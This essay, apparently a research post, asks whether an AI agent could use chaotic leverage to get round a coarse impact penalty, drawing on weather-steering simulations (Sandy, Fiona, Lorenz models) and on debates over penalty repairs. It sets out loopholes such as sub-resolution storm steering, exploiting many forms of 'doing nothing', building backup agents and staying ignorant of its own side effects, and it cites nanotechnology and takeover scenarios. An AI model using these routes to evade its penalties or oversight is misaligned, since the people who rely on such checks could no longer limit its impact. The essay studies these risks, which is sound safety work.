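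A rough calculation suggests why. In the turbulence theory that Valadão and colleagues use, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size. If that held up to 1,000 kilometres, a 1% error in the wind speed at that scale would equal the speed of an eddy one metre across. An agent that knew every metre-wide eddy but misjudged the broad wind by 1% would gain very little from knowing the eddies.

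This helps the agent because it could forecast a storm several days ahead without tracking disturbances as small as a butterfly's. But if it also has to push at the larger scale, the push may not be small. Speeding up a wind of 10 metres per second by 1%, over a square 1,000 kilometres on each side and through the lowest 10 kilometres of the atmosphere, takes about 7 × 10^15 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station would need about 80 days to produce. A summary that included electricity use or fuel sales would probably reflect that much energy.

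Hurricanes are also hard to steer in some ways. Fitzgerald (2016), in *Chaos limits predictability of hurricane intensities*, reports Kieu and Moon's finding that a hurricane's wind speed can be predicted at most about three days ahead. Their simulated hurricanes approached the same limiting wind speed whatever their starting conditions, then varied chaotically around it. Better knowledge of the surrounding atmosphere would improve these forecasts more than better knowledge of the storm's initial state. An agent that wanted a stronger or weaker storm would therefore do better to change the storm's surroundings, such as the sea temperature, than its early winds.

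The agent's forecasting model might also fail to show chaotic leverage. Palmer describes how Selz and Craig tested an AI weather model called Pangu. They made the initial difference between two forecasts a thousand times smaller than usual. In a physics-based model the small-scale differences then grew rapidly, but in Pangu they didn't. An agent that planned with a model like Pangu would conclude that tiny nudges do nothing. To steer with such nudges, it would need a forecasting model that also reproduced the growth of tiny errors. AI models trained on ordinary weather data have little chance to learn this growth, because the data already contain large errors at small scales.

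### Acting once or correcting repeatedly

Most of these difficulties concern an agent that disturbs its environment once and then waits. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts discusses a story of this kind, in which a boxed AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, and a long chain of events ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the argument ridiculous because some link in the chain will depend on something inherently unpredictable. It compares the problem to planning a pinball shot, which no intelligence could do if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns.

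Skilled pinball players don't plan far ahead. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's post pointed out that they keep the ball where they can control it and away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Another reader called chaotic systems steerable because sensitive dependence lets someone who knows the present state well move the system a long way with a weak push. AI Impacts likewise thinks people can partly control the weather if they adjust their inputs every day to deal with growing uncertainty.

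Suppose any departure from the agent's planned path doubles every day, and the agent can measure the system's state to within a millionth of its full range. If the agent acts only once, its error grows to the full range in about 20 days. If it instead measures and cancels the departure each day, the remaining error is at most one millionth of the range, and grows to at most two millionths by the next day. The agent can then follow a path for a year, even though it can't forecast the system more than about 20 days ahead.

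The agent has to choose a path that the system could nearly follow by itself, so that it needs only small corrections. In this example the corrections never exceed three millionths of the range, and a coarse summary would probably miss any one of them. But with instruments accurate only to one part in a hundred, they could reach 3% of the range. So the agent still needs to see finer detail than the summary records, though not with the extreme precision that a single nudge would require. The section "What experiments on steering chaotic systems have found" covers attempts to steer simulated weather this way.

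Repeated correction also affects what the penalty predictor should take into account. Suppose the agent wants a dry day 60 days from now. On the first day, neither the planner nor the penalty predictor can forecast what the weather would be without the agent. But if the penalty predictor includes the agent's future corrections, it will predict a dry day with the agent on and only the usual chance of one with the agent off, and the penalty will work as Armstrong and Levinstein intended. If it instead models the agent as stopping after today's correction, it will give day 60 the usual chance of rain whether or not the agent makes that correction, and it won't detect any effect on day 60 until that day is about 20 days away.

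### How much information steering needs

Control theory gives a minimum for how much an agent must keep learning. Suppose the agent knows only that the departure from its path lies somewhere in an interval of width w. By the next day the interval has grown to 2w. A message of R bits can tell the agent which of 2^R equal parts contains the true value, which leaves it with an interval of width

2w / 2^R

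The agent needs one bit of information a day to keep its uncertainty from growing. With less, its uncertainty grows until control fails, however clever the agent is.

The data-rate theorem extends this to systems that are unstable in several directions at once. For a linear system in which departures in direction i grow by a factor a_i at each step, the agent can keep the system under control only if it receives information at a rate of

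R > sum of log2(a_i) over all directions with a_i > 1

To steer a chaotic system, an agent must receive information at least as fast as the instability creates uncertainty. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos* (2025) gives the predictability horizon as inversely proportional to the rate at which a system produces entropy, which for a chaotic system measures how quickly new uncertainty appears. An agent will therefore tend to need a higher data rate to steer a system with a shorter horizon.

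The minimum information rate can be low. If the large-scale weather had a million unstable directions, each with errors that doubled every two days, the agent would need at least 500,000 bits a day, or about 60 kilobytes, which is less than most photographs. An agent with access to satellites and weather stations would receive far more data than this, but only the part that reduced its uncertainty about the unstable directions would count toward the minimum.

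Controlling every eddy in one cubic kilometre of the turbulent air in Valadão and colleagues' example would require roughly 10^23 bits per second, if each of the smallest eddies counts as one unstable direction. No plausible network of sensors could supply information at that rate. The agent would have to leave the small eddies uncontrolled and treat them as noise that keeps disturbing the larger flow. Its corrections would have to be strong enough to cancel that noise after it had grown, which might make them large enough for the summary to record.

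The theorem also gives only a necessary condition. An agent may know exactly how the wind is departing from the intended path and still have no way to push it back. It needs equipment that can act on every unstable direction that matters, in the right place and before the departure grows too large. A data centre's cooling fans can change the air around one building, but the next correction to a storm developing over an ocean may have to be made a thousand kilometres away.

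Other controllers can also interfere. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post, one reader argued that someone with a faster feedback loop can cancel an intruder's small influence with much less intelligence. They can also base some decisions on random numbers that the intruder can't predict. These defenses may protect a power grid or a company better than the weather, which nobody is correcting.

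An agent that steers by repeated correction also depends on staying connected. An agent that runs a data centre with a live weather feed can keep adjusting, but an oracle that answers one question and then shuts down has only a single nudge, so it is limited by how far ahead it can predict. If the agent's operators cut the feed in the example above, its error would grow to about 1% of the full range after 13 days and to the full range a week later.

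## What experiments on steering chaotic systems have found

Physicists have used small pushes to steer real chaotic systems in the laboratory, and NASA engineers have used them to steer a spacecraft. The weather results come only from simulations, and most of the pushes in those simulations were large enough to appear in a coarse summary.

### Holding a system on an unstable orbit

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method, now called OGY, for making a chaotic system behave regularly. Such a system has many regular motions, called unstable periodic orbits, that it could follow forever if undisturbed. It never settles into one because even the smallest departure from the orbit grows. An experimenter using OGY waits until the system comes close to one of these orbits by itself, then makes small changes to its parameters to keep it there (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2026,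 *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*).

The logistic map, a simple model of an animal population, is enough to show the steps:

x → r x (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of its maximum, and r is a growth rate that the experimenter can adjust slightly. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic.

1. Find an unstable orbit. The simplest is the value that the map sends back to itself, which is 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7436.
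2. Measure how the system responds nearby. If x differs from this value by d, it will differ by about −1.9d one step later. Raising r by c for one step adds about 0.19c, so the next difference is roughly −1.9d + 0.19c.
3. Set a limit on c, such as 0.01, which is about a quarter of one percent of r. The two terms cancel when c is about 10d, so the experimenter has to wait until d is below 0.001. If x visited all values between 0 and 1 equally often, this would take about 500 steps.
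4. Apply the correction. If d is 0.0008, the experimenter raises r from 3.900 to 3.908 for one step, and the next difference is less than a hundredth as large. Without the correction, x would be nowhere near the orbit ten steps later.
5. Measure again at every step, because noise keeps producing new departures.

In a system with several variables, departures grow in some directions and shrink in others, so the experimenter has to cancel only the growing part.

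An experimenter can do this without knowing the system's equations, because numbers like −1.9 and 0.19 can be estimated by watching the system for a while. William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano used the method in a laboratory the same year, on a thin magnetic ribbon that was buckling chaotically in an oscillating magnetic field. They kept the ribbon moving regularly by making small changes to the field.

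OGY needs no long forecast either, so it is much less demanding than planning a hurricane weeks ahead. But the experimenter can choose only among orbits the system already has, and must wait for the system to come near one. The result is also easy to notice. A summary might not show a change of a quarter of one percent in a growth rate, but any summary that includes the population will show that it has stopped fluctuating.

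### Reaching a chosen state sooner

An experimenter can avoid most of the waiting by steering the system towards the place where control begins. Troy Shinbrot, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke worked out how to do this, also in 1990, and called it targeting.

The doubling map shows how much time steering saves. If the target is an interval one millionth as wide as the map's full range, an unsteered path takes about a million steps on average to land there. Suppose instead that an experimenter may nudge the starting value by up to half a millionth of the full range in either direction. The possible starting values then span one millionth of the range, and this span doubles at every step until it covers the full range after 20 steps. At least one allowed nudge therefore reaches the target within 20 steps, wherever the target is.

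To pick that nudge, the experimenter has to know the starting value and control the nudge to about one part in a trillion. If the experimenter instead measures and corrects at every step, measurements accurate to one ten-millionth would be enough, and no single correction would have to exceed the original limit. Shinbrot and several of the others later used targeting on the magnetic ribbon, so it also works on a physical object with real noise.

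Targeting is the closest laboratory equivalent of chaotic leverage, because the experimenter chooses both the outcome and the small disturbance that leads to it. However, a ribbon in a controlled field has only a few variables that matter, and the experimenter can measure it every cycle.

### A spacecraft's route to a comet

NASA launched the ISEE-3 spacecraft in 1978 to study the solar wind. It orbited L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where a spacecraft can keep pace with Earth. Orbits around L1 are unstable. Under the standard equations for motion near L1, a deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 23 days, so a push that puts the spacecraft one kilometre off its path leaves it about 150 kilometres off after 115 days.

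Robert Farquhar, a NASA mission designer, saw that the craft could reach a comet with the fuel left from its first mission. Controllers moved it away from L1 in 1982 and sent it past the Moon five times. These flybys also amplify small pushes, because a slight change in how close the craft comes to the Moon changes the direction in which it leaves. The last flyby, in December 1983, took it within about 120 kilometres of the lunar surface and sent it out of the Earth–Moon system. It crossed the tail of comet Giacobini–Zinner in September 1985.

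This was a deliberate use of instability outside the laboratory, over tens of millions of kilometres. Conditions were unusually good because only a few bodies had much effect on the craft's path, and astronomers could predict their positions years ahead. Space is also nearly free of the noise that spoils weather forecasts. The controllers could track the craft by radio, correct its course, and directly push the object they wanted to move. An agent that wanted to steer a hurricane would have none of these advantages, except perhaps the tracking.

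### Keeping the Lorenz model on one wing

The first step from steering spacecraft towards steering weather is a three-variable model that Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified picture of convection. Plotted over time, the model's state traces two loops that look like a butterfly's wings. It circles one wing, then switches to the other at irregular times. Researchers often treat the wings as two weather regimes and ask how small a push will keep the system in the one they prefer.

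In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022), Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried to keep the Lorenz model on one wing of its attractor. One run of the model served as "nature", which the controller could observe only with errors. The controller made a set of slightly different forecasts from its best estimate of the present state. If only some of them switched wings, the difference between those that did and those that did not gave the direction for the push. When the forecasts extended far enough ahead, pushes smaller than 3% of the observation error kept nature on one wing.

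This is the most worrying of the Lorenz results for a coarse penalty. Anyone who measured the system with the same instruments before and after a single push would see no difference beyond ordinary noise. The controller succeeds because it combines many noisy observations with a forecast and can keep pushing for as long as a switch seems likely. Unlike any weather agent, it also has a perfect copy of nature's equations and can change nature's variables directly.

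Liu and colleagues made the forecast less accurate by giving their controller an approximation of the Lorenz model and adding random noise to the system's motion. At each step, the controller measures how quickly small differences are growing. When the rate passes a threshold, it searches for the smallest set of pushes that will keep the system within bounds for the next ten steps. In one run, the controller acted at 201 of 2,000 steps, and the system stayed on one wing throughout.

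They report that control took only 10^-3 to 10^-4 of the system's energy, which sounds like very little. But this "energy" is a ratio of squares:

control energy / total energy = u² / (X² + Y² + Z²)

u is the size of the push, and X, Y and Z are the model's three variables. A ratio of 10^-4 therefore means a push 1% as large as the state, and 10^-3 means about 3%. Most of the pushes were smaller than 0.5, while X ranges over roughly 40 units. If a summary sorted X into a hundred bins, each would be about 0.4 wide, so a push of 0.5 along X would always move it into a different bin.

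*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) also tests a second Lorenz model, from 1984, which represents the jet stream and the large eddies that draw energy from it. The controller was designed to keep the eddies below a set strength. The paper reports that the control energy stayed below 2% of the total for most of the simulation. Because energy scales with the square of amplitude, that allows pushes up to 14% as large as the state.

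Timing greatly affects how much energy control takes. In an earlier preprint of the study, Liu, Huang and Lall started the 1963 model close to the boundary between the wings. The early pushes often exceeded 1.0, and the control energy rose above 0.5% of the total, then fell once the system had settled near one wing. When they made the controller wait for greater instability before acting, it acted less often but used more energy overall. Instability amplifies a push, but a controller that waits until the system is about to switch may be too late to use a small one.

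### Moving Hurricane Sandy in simulation

Huang and colleagues propose using the same idea against real disasters and call it "Weather Jiu-Jitsu". They tested it with Aurora, a forecasting model trained on records of past weather. In each test they changed the simulated atmosphere once, at two or three places, several days before the worst of the event.

The researchers chose the places to change using a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly neighbouring parcels of air separate over a fixed period. At the places chosen for Hurricane Sandy, a small separation would grow about 20-fold in two days. The changes imitated cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles that make water vapour freeze and give off heat. These changes warmed the air by about 7 to 10 °C and dried it.

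Changes made a week before landfall moved Sandy's simulated track by about 322 kilometres (200 miles). Similar changes upstream of the 2021 Texas freeze made its coldest temperatures about 10 °C milder. Under favourable conditions, a single change made a 2022 atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air that brings heavy rain) carry about 5% less moisture.

Huang (2026), in *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, gives a fuller account of the Sandy experiments. The main one used three discs of air, each 300 kilometres in radius, and moved the storm 361 kilometres. The heating was stronger than in the essay, at 13 to 21 °C depending on height. (Huang also reports a shift of 323 kilometres from heating higher and drier levels, which may be the version in the essay.) Smaller or less careful interventions did much less:

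| Version of the experiment | Shift in Sandy's position after seven days |
|---|---|
| Three chosen sites, 300 km radius, 60% freezing efficiency | 361 km |
| Same seeding at random sites, average of five attempts | 98 km |
| Chosen sites, 30% efficiency | 121 km |
| Chosen sites, 10% efficiency | 9 km |
| Chosen sites, 100 km radius | 18 km |
| Chosen sites, 10 km radius | 0 km |

Choosing the sites made the shift almost four times as large, which is good evidence that knowledge of the flow can replace some brute force. But at the 10% efficiency that Huang calls near-realistic, the shift was nine kilometres, which would hardly matter to a city in the storm's path.

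Over the first five days, even the main experiment moved the storm only about 36 kilometres. Sandy then reached the region where it turned, and a small difference in its position relative to a trough of low pressure determined whether it headed for New Jersey or out to sea. Over the next two days, the shift grew tenfold. The same region would also amplify a forecasting error, so an agent that misjudged Sandy's position on the fifth day by 36 kilometres could miss its target by hundreds of kilometres, unless it could correct the storm's course in time.

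Huang also tried to move Sandy by warming air over the Pacific. Large-scale waves in the jet stream carried the effect to the Atlantic in about 90 hours. Warming of up to 2.5 °C at three sites, each spread over more than a thousand kilometres, moved the storm 508 kilometres. Warming sites chosen by their Lyapunov exponent moved it only 100 kilometres. Huang found the effective longitude by testing 25 sites. An agent with a fast weather model could search in the same way without first understanding why some sites work better than others.

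### How small the pushes really were

These changes are small compared with the whole atmosphere but very large by engineering standards. The three discs in the main Sandy experiment cover about 850,000 square kilometres. According to Huang, actual seeding campaigns cover 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres and increase precipitation there by 5 to 15%.

By a rough calculation, the air in the three discs between the lowest and highest heated levels has a mass of about 2 × 10^15 kilograms. Warming it by 17 °C, the average in the experiment, takes about 3 × 10^19 joules, or about a thousand years' output from a one-gigawatt power station. Freezing water vapour would release this energy, so the seeding crew would not have to supply it. But the air would lose about 12 cubic kilometres of water in a single step, and its relative humidity would fall from about 85% to below 20%.

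A coarse summary that included regional temperature, humidity or rainfall would certainly show this. The largest experiment therefore provides little evidence about a disturbance that starts below the summary's resolution, and the experiments with less seeding suggest that such a disturbance would have almost no effect within a week. Huang presents the work as a theoretical study of sensitivity and accepts that the main experiment is beyond present abilities. Repeated seeding over several days might work with smaller pushes, but nobody has yet tested that on Sandy.

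Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, objected in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land* that the moved storm still passed dangerously close to Nantucket, Martha's Vineyard and Cape Cod, so somebody else might suffer the damage and sue. That risk is a serious obstacle for a government, but harm to Nantucket would not deter an agent that cares only about its own data centre unless its penalty counted that harm.

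His other objection applies to any agent. A smaller push needs more time to grow, so the agent has to make it earlier, when the outcome is harder to predict. Emanuel said he did not know where the best balance lies. Chaotic leverage requires a push that is too small to show up in the summary but late enough for the agent to predict its effect, and there may be no such push.

### Turning Hurricane Fiona into a stronger storm

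In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) ran a search more like one a planning agent would run, to find extreme storms that have never happened but plausibly could. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They then searched for a slightly different starting state that would produce a severe storm two days later off the US coast, near where Hurricane Sandy came ashore.

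They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a learned component. Because a computer can differentiate the whole model, it can calculate how each detail of the starting state affects the outcome. The search changes the starting state a little in the helpful direction, runs the forecast again, and repeats this 1,000 times. The score it tries to minimise is, in simplified form,

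J = distance from the wanted outcome + α × size of the initial change

with a further term that discourages abrupt changes in the first hour. The number α sets how heavily the initial change counts.

Without any changes, the model's version of Fiona reached a central pressure of 976 hectopascals near Nova Scotia (lower pressure means a stronger storm). With the changes found by the search, the storm turned sharply west and reached 919 hectopascals off the mid-Atlantic coast, compared with 940 for Sandy. Hakim and Agrawal then made 1,000 random changes of similar average size. None of the resulting storms came close to the one from the search in either strength or position. They also found storms stronger than Sandy by starting from four other hurricanes.

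This is the clearest demonstration in simulated weather of the difference between a butterfly effect and chaotic leverage. The random changes were about as large as the selected one, but only the selected one produced the storm the researchers wanted.

The score also resembles an impact penalty that stops counting very early. It counts what the search changes at the start and adds nothing for the damage a storm might do two days later. Hakim and Agrawal varied the weight on the initial change:

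| Weight on the initial change | Central pressure after two days |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| Standard | 919 hPa |
| 5 times standard | 940 hPa |
| 10 times standard | 950 hPa |
| So heavy that no change is allowed | 976 hPa |

A heavier weight does restrain the search here, because the score, unlike a coarse penalty, includes the push itself in full detail.

Some of the changes were not small by ordinary standards. Fiona's central pressure was already 8 hectopascals lower at the start, and much of the later strengthening came from a trough in the jet stream. On the second day, the air about five kilometres up in this trough was −22 °C. The coldest reading for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, in records going back to 1963, is −21 °C. So the search had pushed the weather close to the limit of what has been recorded there.

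The intervention on Hurricane Humberto is harder to detect from a summary. The storm's initial central pressure was the same with and without the changes, to the nearest hectopascal, yet it ended at 936 instead of 984. The intervention would not have shown up in a list that recorded only central pressure at the start, but it probably would have shown up in one that included upper-air winds and temperatures, since Hakim and Agrawal describe the changes there as similar to Fiona's or larger.

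They acknowledge that the model's grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core and that the simulated Fiona was much weaker than the real one. The storm survived in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, with pressures of 927 and 929 hectopascals, which is somewhat reassuring. But nobody has yet run it in a detailed conventional model. The search could also change the air anywhere on the planet at once, which no machine can do.

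### What learned weather models leave out

Aurora and NeuralGCM also have a more basic problem as evidence about chaos. Learned weather models tend to lack the butterfly effect, as Selz and Craig (2023) found with Pangu in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

Selz and Craig (2026) tested several later models in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* and found that all still failed to reproduce the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny disturbances grew no faster than larger ones. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise.

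Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four recent models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, differences between forecasts spread from smaller to larger weather patterns over time, as they should. But in NeuralGCM, differences at a scale of about 400 kilometres started more than ten times too weak and remained too weak. The other three models started with about as much variation at that scale as the conventional forecast, whose variation had no room left to grow, so the test is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a very small push. It also covered only one five-day period in June 2021.

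*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation. Learned weather models train on coarse data that leave out the small, fast motions through which tiny errors grow. A model can learn the average effect of these motions on the large-scale weather without learning how they amplify a disturbance.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on another Lorenz model, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network that trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When the same kind of network trained on all the variables at every time step, tiny disturbances grew quickly, as in the true system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

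They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, but tiny disturbances in it grew more like those in a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call this the real butterfly effect, since the data behind it still lack the smallest motions.

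Learned and physics-based models behave similarly for large disturbances, so the Sandy and Fiona results may well hold in a conventional model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) compares the two kinds of model by following optimised disturbances to several cyclones in the learned model FuXi and the physics-based model WRF. But the Sandy and Fiona results are not evidence that a very small push would work, because Aurora and NeuralGCM leave out the growth that such a push relies on. They also leave out the growth of unplanned small disturbances, so steering probably looks more reliable in these models than it would be in the real atmosphere.

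The detailed physics-based models that an agent would need to plan very small nudges also take far more computing than learned models. Chen and colleagues report that learned models can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones. The fast search that lets the Sandy and Fiona experiments run with little computing is therefore available mainly for larger pushes, which are more likely to show up in a summary.

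### What each result assumed

Computing was the least demanding requirement in most of these experiments. Hakim and Agrawal ran each search on a single graphics processor. The experiments differ much more in what the controllers could observe and change.

| Experiment | What the controller observed | What it could change | Would a coarse summary record the push? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic ribbon | The ribbon's motion, on every cycle | The magnetic field around it | Probably not, though it might record the steadier motion |
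| ISEE-3 | The craft's path, by radio tracking | The craft's own speed and direction | Probably not |
| Lorenz model, Miyoshi and Sun | All three variables, with errors | All three variables | Not a single push, if its readings were as noisy as the controller's |
| Lorenz model, Liu and colleagues | All three variables, in a noisy system | All three variables | Often, with a hundred bins per variable |
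| Hurricane Sandy | The simulated atmosphere on a grid of about 28 km | Heat and moisture in three discs 600 km wide | Yes, in the main experiment |
| Hurricane Fiona | The simulated atmosphere on a grid of about 300 km | Everything in the starting state except water | Yes, if it included the upper air |

Small pushes worked best where the system had few important variables and the controller could act on it directly. The weather simulations involved far larger systems and used far larger pushes. There is no example yet of anyone steering a storm, even in simulation, with a disturbance too small to show up in a reasonably long list of weather variables.

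Steering the weather with small pushes might still be possible. Huang and colleagues applied each disturbance only once, but they expect a working system to correct the weather repeatedly, and repeated correction allowed Miyoshi and Sun to use such small pushes. A fair test would use a detailed physics-based model, give the controller realistic observations, and limit each push to changes that wouldn't show up in a coarse summary.

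### No test with a trained agent

None of these experiments gave an AI agent an impact penalty and let it learn to avoid the penalty. Liu and colleagues' controller solves a new optimisation problem whenever the system becomes unstable. Huang used a diagnostic and a survey of sites to select the disturbances, and Hakim and Agrawal searched for a single starting state. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, could also control chaotic systems, but Liu and colleagues think it often takes too much computing to be practical.

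The simulations Krakovna and colleagues used to study impact penalties include conveyor belts and vases, but nothing that makes a tiny disturbance grow. There appears to be no published experiment in which a trained agent used chaos to escape an impact penalty, so the evidence that one could is still theoretical.

An experiment on the Lorenz model could test, with little computation, whether agents learn to use chaos to avoid an impact penalty. An experimenter could reward an agent for keeping the system on one wing and let it use either a strong push that works at once or weak pushes whose effects take time to grow. The penalty would be calculated from binned readings that stop before those effects had grown. The experimenter would then compare agents trained with and without the penalty. If both groups used weak pushes equally often, they might have found them easier. If agents used weak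 pushes mainly when trained with the penalty, they would have learned to use chaos because the penalty did not record its effects.

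## Proposed repairs and what each one costs

Researchers have had to judge the proposed repairs by argument because there are no experiments on trained agents. Most of the proposals come from online discussions among the people who raised the problem. Several proposals block one way around the penalty but open another.

### A longer list of variables

If an agent can choose a storm's track without penalty because the summary only counts storms, the designer can add the track, date and place of landfall to the summary. The penalty then covers the steered outcome. When R is the total variation distance, adding variables to the summary never reduces R.

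Harmless changes to many variables can add up to a large penalty. Suppose a million independent yes-or-no variables each have a 50% chance of "yes" when the agent is off, and ordinary work moves each to 50.1%. No single variable changes noticeably, yet the total variation distance for the whole list is about 0.68. With 10,000 variables it would be 0.08, and with a hundred million it would be almost 1. An agent that can estimate such slight shifts would find every task heavily penalised and stop working. Armstrong and Levinstein would include a county's electricity consumption if the agent's share is lost in the noise, but that test considers each variable separately and doesn't limit the combined shift across billions of them.

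The designer therefore has to choose which variables are worth including, and this brings human values back in, as Krakovna expected on AXRP.

Commenters on Armstrong's 2012 post also doubted that a long list would be safe merely because nobody could see a way around it. Armstrong said that with a few million constraints, covering everything from the internet to nearby space, he wouldn't know where to begin looking for a loophole. A commenter replied with the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's remark that one can make a design so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies. The commenter guessed that a loophole-seeker three standard deviations more intelligent than the list's designers would have about a 1% chance of success per attempt. If so, a hundred independent attempts would give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and an agent that searches plans in its own model can make far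 more than a hundred attempts.

### A longer window and the motive to suppress chaos

A penalty that covers only the next ten days misses a storm that the agent has set up for day 40. Extending the window can fix this, but a long window can give the agent a reason to control the weather.

In the invented example below, the agent can forecast storms 60 days ahead, which is probably far beyond what is possible. The summary records where each storm lands, and μ is 1,100. In the baseline, the agent's computer runs but a random event blanks its output. Normal work moves some storms by accident, and the agent foresees where they will go, so normal work has an R of 1 within the long window. The machinery for cancelling those effects has an R of 0.05.

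| Plan | u | Score, 10-day window | Score, 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work normally | 990 | 990 | −110 |
| Work and steer a storm on day 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −100 |
| Work and cancel all effects on the weather | 990 | 935 | 935 |

The agent steers the storm if the window is short, but a longer window leads it to take control of the atmosphere to keep every storm where it would have been without the agent.

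In a comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky predicted that a coarse-grained measure would end with the AI deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto its original path. He thought that giving some variables more weight than others wouldn't help, and that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise would probably exert a lot of power.

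Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its goal is worth between 0 and 1, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1, because doing nothing would score better. The designer therefore needs a penalty of at least 1 for massive nanotechnology and a smaller one for some useful plan. In the table, once the machinery's own R reaches 0.9, the agent does nothing instead of cancelling its effects. An R that high seems achievable if the machinery is large and the summary is varied, but it leaves the designer with an idle agent.

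Yudkowsky answered that doing nothing can be many different physical events. An AI that outputs nothing still gives off electromagnetic radiation from its circuits, and it can vary the timing of its display. If the penalty treats all these variations as the same privileged null action, the AI can choose among them to serve its other goals, which would be chaotic leverage with a guaranteed penalty of zero.

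Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that shuffling electrons one way or another doesn't noticeably change the probabilities it assigns to events outside. This is a good answer if the AI can't forecast the results. If it can, the designer has to score each way of doing nothing by its own predicted effects, and doing nothing may then incur a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's later baseline, in which the AI never turns on, has the same problem, because the heat of an idle computer also moves storms. If the agent in the table foresaw this, doing nothing would score −1,100 and would no longer be the safe option Christiano described.

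Arbital describes a version of the loophole that spans several tasks. An agent told to paint cars pink uses nanomachines that also quietly set up a weather-control system. The system can't undo the weather disturbance from the painting, but it keeps the agent's later tasks from disturbing the weather again. Penalising each task separately could remove this incentive. But the agent could then build a backup agent during one task and, during the next, claim that its own work makes no difference because the backup would have done it anyway.

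Very long windows cause further problems. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises it has slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing all humans would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. They also warn against reversing old changes, since people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

How the penalty combines readings within the window matters too. Naiff and Goel describe a version by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that, at each step t, charges the agent for the change in its distance d from the baseline:

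γ d(t+1) − d(t)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later steps. When the discounted penalties are added up, the distances at all intermediate steps cancel out. If the two worlds start the same, only γ^T d(T) remains, where T is the last step. The agent therefore gets no penalty for steering a storm if the storm's traces have disappeared by the end. In 2012 Armstrong preferred to use the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI that seized the world and then tidied it up would still be penalised for seizing it.

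The window should probably extend as far ahead as the planner can forecast. An agent that acts once can't steer anything beyond that point, and accidental effects beyond it barely change the estimates. To catch an agent that keeps correcting the weather, the penalty must also include its planned corrections. Within the window, recording deaths and damage instead of landfalls would reduce the motive to suppress chaos, because moving a storm from one empty beach to another would add no penalty.

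### Penalising only foreseeable effects

The agent in the table disturbed the weather in ways it could foresee. Most agents can't foresee their effects on the weather, so a penalty limited to foreseeable effects lets them work normally. This repeats Armstrong and Levinstein's defence. The penalty still applies to a steered storm, as long as foreseeability is judged by the agent's own forecasts.

Such a rule might let an agent release poison on unknown victims, a concern raised on Arbital, but that depends on how the designer writes it. Suppose the poison will kill one random person in a town of 1,000. Each resident's risk of death rises by 0.1 percentage points, so a rule that ignores changes below one percentage point in any single variable would register no impact. But the total variation distance for the town as a whole is 1, because somebody will certainly die who would otherwise have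 lived. The objection therefore defeats a rule that tests each variable separately, but not the coarse penalty in general.

A cost that is harder to avoid is that the agent gains from ignorance. In the earlier example of a coast divided into a hundred stretches, R is zero while the agent has no idea where its work will send the hurricane. If it then reads a perfect forecast and learns that the storm will hit stretch 17 instead of stretch 62, R becomes 1. In general, where s is a piece of information that the agent might learn and that is equally likely whether or not it runs,

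average over s of TV(P given s, Q given s) ≥ TV(P, Q)

Learning more can never lower the agent's expected penalty for a fixed plan, and often raises it. The agent therefore has a reason not to investigate its own side effects, which is a problem in a system that people rely on to notice dangers.

Christiano suggested a way to depend less on the agent's beliefs. If a chaotic system receives enough real randomness, such as from quantum events, the actual probabilities of its outcomes also barely change when someone changes one small input. He compared this to a coin he will flip tomorrow, whose odds don't depend on what he does now, even if he is omniscient. A penalty based on real probabilities would count the poison, ignore accidental changes in next year's hurricanes and give the agent no reason to stay ignorant. But someone would have to estimate those probabilities, and the agent may be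 the only one available to do it. The argument is also weaker for next week's weather, because quantum noise may not have time to grow by then.

### A weaker predictor, or chaos moved into the baseline

Krakovna named two possible ways to keep accidental butterfly effects out of the impact penalty. One is to measure impact much as people do, with a weak model of the world that doesn't capture butterfly effects. The other is to separate butterfly effects from other effects and add them to the world in which the agent does nothing. She doubted both because she thought AI systems could cause butterfly effects on purpose.

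A weak predictor lets the agent do its work, but the designer would be deliberately creating the gap between predictor and planner that lets the agent steer without a penalty. For example, the predictor might forecast ten days ahead while the planner can forecast fourteen.

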